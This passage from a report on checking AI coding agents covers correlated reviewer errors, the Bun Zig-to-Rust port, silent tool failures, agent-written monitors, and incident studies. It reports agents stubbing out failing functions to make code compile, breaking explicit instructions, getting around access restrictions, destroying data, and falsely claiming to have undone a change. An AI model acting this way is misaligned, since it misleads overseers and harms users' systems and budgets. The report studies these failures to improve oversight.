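People may also disagree about what counts as a detection. *CR-Bench-v2* uses three models to judge whether a comment identifies the known bug. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority verdict of three experts on 71.7% of 60 comments, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The models mostly ranked the reviewers the same way but gave different rates, so the one-third figure is approximate.

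### When reviewers make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy for a high miss rate is to add reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection and proposes that several independent agents must all approve a change. It acknowledges that an unsure human reviewer will usually say so, while a model may approve without comment.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty patches and their errors are independent, 4% of faulty patches get past both. If they always miss the same patches, 20% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

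Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, because different programmers had found the same parts of the task difficult.

Language models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and recorded when each was wrong. Among ten judges built from five open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. To express what that costs, they use a formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$:

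$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone.

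The effect on misses is easy to calculate. When two reviewers have the same miss rate $m$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share of faulty patches that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

The table applies this to two reviewers who each miss 20% of faulty patches and object to 10% of sound ones. The operator accepts a patch only if both approve. The correlations in the table are those Hossain and colleagues measured by comparing answers, not by reviewing code.

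| Correlation between errors | Faulty patches accepted | Sound patches rejected | Approval multiplies the odds of soundness by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 19% | 20 |
| 0.07 (a leading model and an open-weight one) | 5% | 18% | 16 |
| 0.21 (the ten open-weight judges) | 7% | 17% | 11 |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 13% | 14% | 6.6 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20% | 10% | 4.5 |

A second reviewer still helps at a correlation of 0.56, but the multiplier is only a third of what it would be if the reviewers were independent. Choosing a less similar model lowers the correlation, but weaker models make more errors of their own. A vote among six leading models and five open-weight ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote among GPT, Claude and Grok.

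It is less clear whether using a second reviewer from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

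Some of that last effect may come from faulty labels. Suppose three judges err independently, each on 4% of the pairs, and 4% of the gold labels are wrong. On the mislabelled pairs, all three usually give the right answer and get marked wrong together. Each judge then appears to be right about 92% of the time, close to the measured figures, and the correlation between their apparent errors is 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changes the correlation, but they tested this on the ten open-weight judges, which were right only about 63% of the time. Those judges made so many mistakes of their own that label errors would have little effect on the correlation.

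Switching to a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. Here too, the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written down.

Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer's reading of it. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, some told to find holes in the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that would let an attacker learn about encrypted messages. Further argument among the agents didn't expose the mistake, but a single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

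Jain and colleagues measured how much running the code adds to a trained verifier. Their agent solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt, and at least one of 26 attempts passed on 64.4% of them. Choosing among the attempts with either a trained verifier or generated tests raised the score to about 42–43%, and using both raised it to 51%. The tests gave direct evidence but left many patches tied, and the verifier could tell tied patches apart. On about 13% of tasks, the combined method chose a patch that failed even though the agent had written one that would have passed.

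## Detecting failures when nobody is watching

The tests and reviews described so far mostly check a patch before anyone relies on it. Some coding agents now work for days on changes that no person reads individually, and some write programs that keep running long after the agent has finished. A fault may then remain in code that only models have reviewed, or appear later because the program's environment has changed.

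### A port that keeps its oracle

A long run can still have an oracle if an older program already does the same job. Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, is one example. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to release each piece of memory at the right moment, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Claude agents translate Bun, which he created, from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He thinks a small team would have needed a year for its 535,496 lines. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.)

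Bun's tests are TypeScript programs, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. The same suite, with about a million individual checks, could be used to test the new version. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, considers this crucial to the project. Willison also describes an AI-assisted port of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine, which also had extensive tests.

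The work on Bun ran through about 50 automated workflows:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, with up to 64 agents working at once.
4. They got Bun's basic commands to start.
5. They ran the test suite and repaired whatever failed. In the first two days of full runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

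At least two other Claude instances reviewed each change, seeing the diff but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They caught some faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the code passed a block of memory to a library that would use it later, but Rust released the block immediately.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output, so the agents were not running unattended. When the goal was to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, and some wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

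Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, doubts that Bun's test suite will catch the bugs in a million new lines of code, because it missed so many in the Zig code. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Bun's leadership, so he is hardly neutral, but his technical point doesn't depend on that.

Besides the test suite, the compiler rules out many of the old memory faults, and the model reviewers read every line. But the port follows the Zig code closely and still contains sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. The suite also can't detect changes to behaviour that users rely on but no test covers. After merging the port, the Bun team ran 11 rounds of automated security review, which found faults to address, though some may have been in the Zig version too.

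A tester can run the old and new versions of a program on any input, including inputs that the test suite doesn't cover, and compare the outputs, much as UTBoost compares an agent's patch with the reference patch. However, this comparison treats the old program's bugs as correct, and it cannot check features that the old program never had.

### Signals that remain without an oracle

Most new work has no predecessor to compare it with. An operator who isn't reading the results then has five kinds of signal left:

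- The program crashes or returns an error.
- A check on one of its assumptions fails, such as a check that a price is never negative.
- A measured outcome gets worse, such as the number of orders completed per hour.
- Two independent sources disagree when they should match.
- A user complains.

The made-up Django patch from earlier, which fixes the line-break bug but accidentally bans email addresses as usernames, shows how these differ. It never crashes, because rejecting a username is normal behaviour. A check that the patch rejects usernames with line breaks would pass. Hourly sign-ups would fall on a busy site, but on a site with three sign-ups a week the drop could take a month to notice. Running the new validator on existing usernames would expose the fault at once, if somebody thought to do it. Otherwise the operator has to wait for a complaint from someone who couldn't open an account.

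If the patch had instead accepted names that it should reject, sign-ups wouldn't fall and the new users would have no reason to complain.

### Faults that produce no error message

Crashes and errors are the easiest signals for an agent to use, because they arrive as text that describes a problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much agents depend on that text. Six models attempted 24 tasks in which they called tools to book travel, trade shares or manage files. In most of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan made one tool call go wrong partway through.

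Three of the faults were loud, meaning the tool returned an explicit error because it timed out, was no longer available, or rejected an argument's name. The quiet fault was a plausible but wrong answer, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
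| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault added | 26.8% |

The 58.8% figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because agents also reported problems in over a quarter of the trials without an added fault. Some of those reports were justified, since the simulated tools produce their own errors, such as messages about a low balance. Prompting agents to check each result didn't improve detection. Models trained to reason at length reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without that training, but changed their plans more often.

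Wrong values did not clearly reduce the share of runs that ended in the right state. This may reflect the experiment's design more than the danger of wrong values. Only the returned value was wrong, and the underlying data stayed correct, so an agent that didn't need the value could still finish properly. Even without an added fault, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which makes smaller effects hard to detect. A model judged whether the agents had treated a result as a problem, and its agreement with a human reader was decent but not excellent (a kappa of 0.69).

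The failed directory change in the Git run described earlier was silent in the same way. To catch such a failure, an agent has to compare what it received with something else it knows.

### Programs that carry their own checks

The agents in that experiment were present when the tool failed. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studies programs that run after the agent has gone. An agent first writes a program that performs a task by fixed rules, without calling a language model at each step. The agent runs the program, studies its mistakes and revises it, keeping a new version only if it performs the task better. Then the program runs alone, and only an alarm can bring the agent back.

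They used five tasks:

- In Seaquest, an arcade game, the program steers a submarine that rescues divers.
- In Kangaroo, another arcade game, it has to clear levels.
- In Craftax, it plays a survival game.
- In service autoscaling, it adds and removes copies of a simulated online service to meet hourly performance targets.
- In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from the data of simulated apps.

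The main results come from OpenAI's Codex agent, running the model gpt-6.1-sol. Its programs became good at their tasks. For example, in service autoscaling they met the target in about 15 of 16 hours, up from 0.7 before the agent improved them.

Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed the environment. A change might alter what an action does, delay an observation, or give an app's reply a different meaning. Separate model sessions wrote most of the changes without seeing the programs, and the researchers tried to keep only changes under which the task was still possible. If $J^0$ is a program's average score in the original environment and $J^-$ its average over ten episodes in the changed one, the program has failed when

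$$J^- < \tfrac{1}{2}J^0$$

A Seaquest program that used to average 3.6 rescues per game therefore fails if it averages fewer than 1.8.

In some versions of the setup, the instructions required the agent to write down the assumptions behind its rules and add a check for each. At every step, a check could confirm its assumption, contradict it, or do neither. A check raised an alarm in an episode once it had contradicted its assumption at least three times and more often than it had confirmed it. Cao and colleagues counted a failure as missed if alarms occurred in fewer than half of the episodes.

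The table shows how many failures the Codex programs' own checks and two other detectors each missed. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's count of successes in an episode, such as rescues or hours on target, is less than half its normal average. The general monitor uses no task-specific information. It estimates the usual range of many simple statistics from 20 normal episodes and raises an alarm when any of them falls outside its range.

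| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The programs' own checks missed more than half of the failures in four of the five tasks. They also raised false alarms in 21% of Seaquest episodes in which nothing had changed. Making the alarm more sensitive reduced the misses but produced far more false alarms. One more sensitive version missed only 11% of the Seaquest failures but raised alarms in 79% of the unchanged episodes.

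The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. In the full Seaquest set, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. A different selection of changes could have given quite different results. When Cao and colleagues pooled all the programs with checks and allowed for this, the 95% confidence intervals for the miss rate were 40% to 83% in Seaquest, 8% to 100% in Kangaroo, 44% to 83% in service autoscaling and 73% to 93% in AppWorld, so only the AppWorld rate is clearly above half.

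### The divers that swam away

A check can be correct and still miss a complete failure. For example, one Seaquest program has a rule for chasing divers, and one of its checks tests whether touching a diver adds one to the number on board.

1. In the original game, the submarine reaches a diver, the number on board goes up, and the check confirms its assumption. The program averages 3.6 rescues per game.
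2. In the changed game, any diver within 40 pixels of the submarine turns and swims away.
3. The submarine keeps chasing but never touches a diver, so the check has nothing to test and gives no verdict.
4. The checks on steering, firing and oxygen all pass, because those parts of the game haven't changed.
5. The program rescues nobody in ten games, and no alarm goes off.

The program relied on the chase ending in contact, but the agent had never written that assumption down. The general monitor raised an alarm in all ten games because the number of divers on board changed less often than usual.

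A check that stops producing verdicts looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong, unless somebody counts how often it applies. Cao and colleagues learned the normal range of each check's contradictions and raised an alarm outside it, but this missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. Also raising an alarm when confirmations left their normal range cut the misses to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of unchanged episodes. They chose these settings using the same failures, which makes the method look better than it is. With the settings fixed, it missed 11% to 20% of the failures on other sets of Codex programs and 48% on programs by six other models.

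They also left each program unchanged and added checks on 32 statistics chosen at random from the general monitor's list. This reduced the misses to 4% in Seaquest and service autoscaling and to 15% in Kangaroo. The evidence of failure was therefore in the programs' records, but the agents' checks didn't use it.

Checking everything, however, produces too many false alarms. When Codex was told to write monitors that record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors caught every Seaquest failure but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Ranges learned from a handful of episodes are too narrow, and when a monitor checks many of them, at least one number falls outside its range in nearly every episode. For example, if a monitor checks 200 unrelated quantities and each strays outside its range in 3% of normal episodes, it will raise an alarm in $1 - 0.97^{200}$,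 or 99.8%, of normal episodes.

### Changes that do no harm

The outcome rule did much better than the programs' own checks, but the comparison is a little unfair. Cao and colleagues defined a failure as a score below half of normal, and the outcome rule fires when the success count is below half of normal, so it was likely to catch most failures. The result does show that a very simple alarm is enough when the program can measure its own success.

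An AppWorld program can check that it has produced a report but not whether the report is correct. The general monitor was also weak on AppWorld because it doesn't record the formats, identities and nested data that the changes affected.

Where the general monitor caught failures, it also raised alarms over harmless changes. The next table covers changed environments in which the program kept at least half its score.

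| Task | Own checks raised an alarm | Outcome rule raised an alarm | General monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 0% | not available | 40% |
| Craftax | 32% | 7% | 100% |

In the changed Seaquest environments, 82% of the outcome rule's alarms were for real failures, compared with 51% for the programs' own checks and 36% for the general monitor. All three percentages would be lower if harmful changes were rarer. In Craftax, the general monitor raised alarms on 68% of the days when nothing had changed, which made it useless.

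### Telling the agent what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions asked for checks but didn't mention that the program would later run alone. Cao and colleagues had Codex write 16 new programs with one extra paragraph in the instructions. This paragraph explained that nobody would be watching, that only a failed check could call the agent back, and that an alarm in the unchanged game would call it back unnecessarily. They did the same in AppWorld, where the standard instructions already mentioned deployment and alarms.

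| Task and model | Failures missed with standard instructions | Failures missed with the purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, Codex | 69% | 6% |
| AppWorld, Codex | 95% | 0% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| AppWorld, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| AppWorld, gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

In Seaquest, all 16 new Codex programs included a deadline for the next rescue, which none of the standard programs had. Such a check would have caught the fleeing divers, because it measures whether rescues are happening and doesn't depend on the submarine reaching anyone. Without the deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, about as many as the standard programs did. The deadlines also caused most of the false alarms, which rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged episodes.

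The AppWorld programs had no outcome to put a deadline on, so Codex wrote cross-checks. One checks that a filtered search returns the same items as filtering the full list in the program. Another compares each entry in a list with that item's detailed record. Both are metamorphic tests, since they check one output against another. The cross-checks caught all 122 failures and raised no alarms on unchanged days. But only eight different changes caused those failures, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 37%.

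The three open models gained little or nothing. Mistral's good result with the standard instructions is misleading because half of its programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed.

Cao and colleagues had predicted in writing that Codex would still miss at least 30% of the Seaquest failures and at least half of those in AppWorld. It missed fewer in both, and the improvement is more convincing because they didn't expect it. But besides stating a purpose, the added paragraph includes a warning that actions may stop having their usual effects and a request for checks that fail whenever the program can no longer achieve its mission. This comes close to describing the deadline that Codex added. An operator could reasonably use the same wording, but the experiment doesn't show that a statement of purpose alone would be enough.

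This also differs from Kraishan's result, in which an instruction to check each tool result had no effect. Kraishan tested other models, some of them much weaker, so the wording may not explain the difference. But it could still matter, because an agent told to detect a failed mission has something definite to measure, whereas "check each result" doesn't specify what to compare the result with.

### What a late alarm costs

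Detecting a failure is useful only if somebody can act on it. Cao and colleagues called Codex back for every failure, including those that had raised no alarm, without telling it what had changed. Of the failures with no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. Two of the open models repaired few failures in service autoscaling, so an alarm would have helped them less.

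To estimate what the missed alarms cost, the researchers replayed recorded episodes as ten-day deployments in which the environment changes before day 4. The first alarm triggers a repair session, and each deployment gets only one. The value of a deployment is its total success over the ten days, divided by what the program would have achieved had nothing changed. These are the figures for Seaquest programs that failed after the change:

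| What calls the agent back | Value over ten days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 |

The first three days are normal and contribute 0.30, so without a call the program adds only 0.05 over the remaining seven. A repairer who always restored the original score would raise the 0.46 by only 0.01, because the checks rarely trigger a call at the right time.

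Part of the difference between 0.46 and 0.81 comes from the limit of one repair session. In 24 of the 61 deployments, a false alarm from the checks used up that session before the change. If early false alarms didn't use up the session, the value with the programs' own checks would rise to 0.60. That is probably closer to a real deployment, where an operator could call the agent more than once, but it is still well below 0.81.

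Waiting one, two or three days after the general monitor's alarm also lowered the value, by 0.05, 0.14 and 0.21 respectively. An operator could instead schedule an inspection without relying on an alarm. A repair session on day 5 gave a value of 0.77 when the change came before day 4, but only 0.57 when it came before day 6, because the session was then too early to help.

The general monitor's needless alarms also use up repair sessions. In service autoscaling, where a Codex session took 42 minutes on average, the monitor was the better choice over all changed deployments as long as each session was counted as a loss of less than 3.7 days of the program's work.

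The language model GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute for the general monitor. It was given daily summaries of the service and was asked to detect any change. In 57% of the failing deployments it reported a change before one had happened, and the resulting value was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the general monitor. The trajectory monitor described earlier made the opposite error and mostly stayed silent. Codex did far better when it could analyse recordings of Seaquest games afterwards with its own code. It detected a change in all 120 episodes from failing programs and in none of the 80 unchanged ones.

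It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary software. The tasks were games, a simulated service and simulated apps, and none of them involved a software repository. The changes were sudden, and a program that lost 40% of its score didn't count as failing, so the results are of little use for judging slow decline. A web service also has many users and purposes, and may have no single number that shows whether it is working. The improvement process selected programs only by their scores, so it never rewarded good checks. Agents might write better checks if it did.

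### What users report

When no other signal reveals a failure, operators learn of it from the people it harms. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected such reports about coding assistants in ordinary use. From 16,586 issues in 13 public GitHub repositories, they confirmed 547 cases in which an assistant had caused or risked harm without anyone attacking it, and rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity.

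The assistant had broken an explicit instruction in 40% of the cases, destroyed data or code in 24%, got around an access restriction in 18%, and claimed without evidence to have done something in 16%. A case could fall into several categories.

In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code, but it changed a configuration file and the system wouldn't start. Claude then claimed that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. The crash had already made the problem obvious. Without it, the false report could have delayed the discovery.

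In a less visible case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. It chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created other services that duplicated existing ones. Everything worked, and the developer noticed the problem only six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of roughly $30. The cost was measurable, but nobody was monitoring it. A spending alert set at $50 would have gone off within a week or so.

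These cases can't show how often coding assistants cause harm, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Over 65% of the incidents came from bug fixing and from setup or configuration, but people also often use the assistants for those tasks. As Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge, the collection is biased towards failures that someone noticed and found bad enough to report. Quiet failures are therefore probably more common among all incidents than among these 547.

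### Limiting the damage

Some failures will go unnoticed for a while, but operators can also limit the damage they do. That damage depends on how many people a faulty change reaches, how long it stays in place, and whether anyone can undo it.

A staged release limits how many people a failure reaches, because developers give a new version to a few users first and check for problems before releasing it to the rest. Bun's Rust version reached the public this way. According to Sumner, Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and hardly anyone noticed. Willison found Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code in July, when the latest official release was still 1.3.14. The new version was also available in Bun's "canary" channel, for users who opt in to early builds.

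Whether a stage reveals a fault depends on how much use the program gets. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of sessions, the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has a 39% chance of appearing in 5,000 sessions and a 99% chance in 50,000. Somebody also has to recognise it, so a stage with no reported faults is better evidence against crashes than against slightly wrong results. The early users also may not be typical. Claude Code uses Bun for one application, and people who run web servers on Bun may depend on parts that Claude Code doesn't use.

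Rollback means returning to an earlier version, and it limits how long a fault stays in place after someone has found it. It requires a saved copy from before the change and a reliable way to restore it. The configuration file case shows that the agent's own report isn't enough, so a separate program should compare the restored files with the saved ones. Rollback works well for code, but it can't recover money already spent, and restoring an old database may erase legitimate changes users have made since.

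Restricted permissions can prevent some damage. During the Bun port, agents sharing the same files ran Git commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner forbade those commands in the instructions. For the heavier tests, which could exhaust the machine's resources, he went beyond instructions and had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The caps didn't cover disk space, so the machine still ran out of it and crashed several times.

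Al Hasan and Biswas recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, saving a checkpoint to roll back to, and requiring a person's approval for sensitive operations. They base these recommendations on the incidents and didn't test whether they work. Their data suggest that written rules restrict agents only weakly, since breaking an explicit instruction was the most common problem they found. An agent that writes documentation, for example, may need to read a whole project but doesn't need to delete a database, and the operator can enforce that limit by withholding the database password.

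Requiring approval brings back the human reviewer, with the drawbacks and missed failures described earlier, but for far fewer decisions than reading every patch. If nobody is available, the agent has to wait. That delay is reasonable for the few irreversible actions, such as sending a password to an outside service or deleting the only copy of a file, because even a perfect detector would raise the alarm too late.
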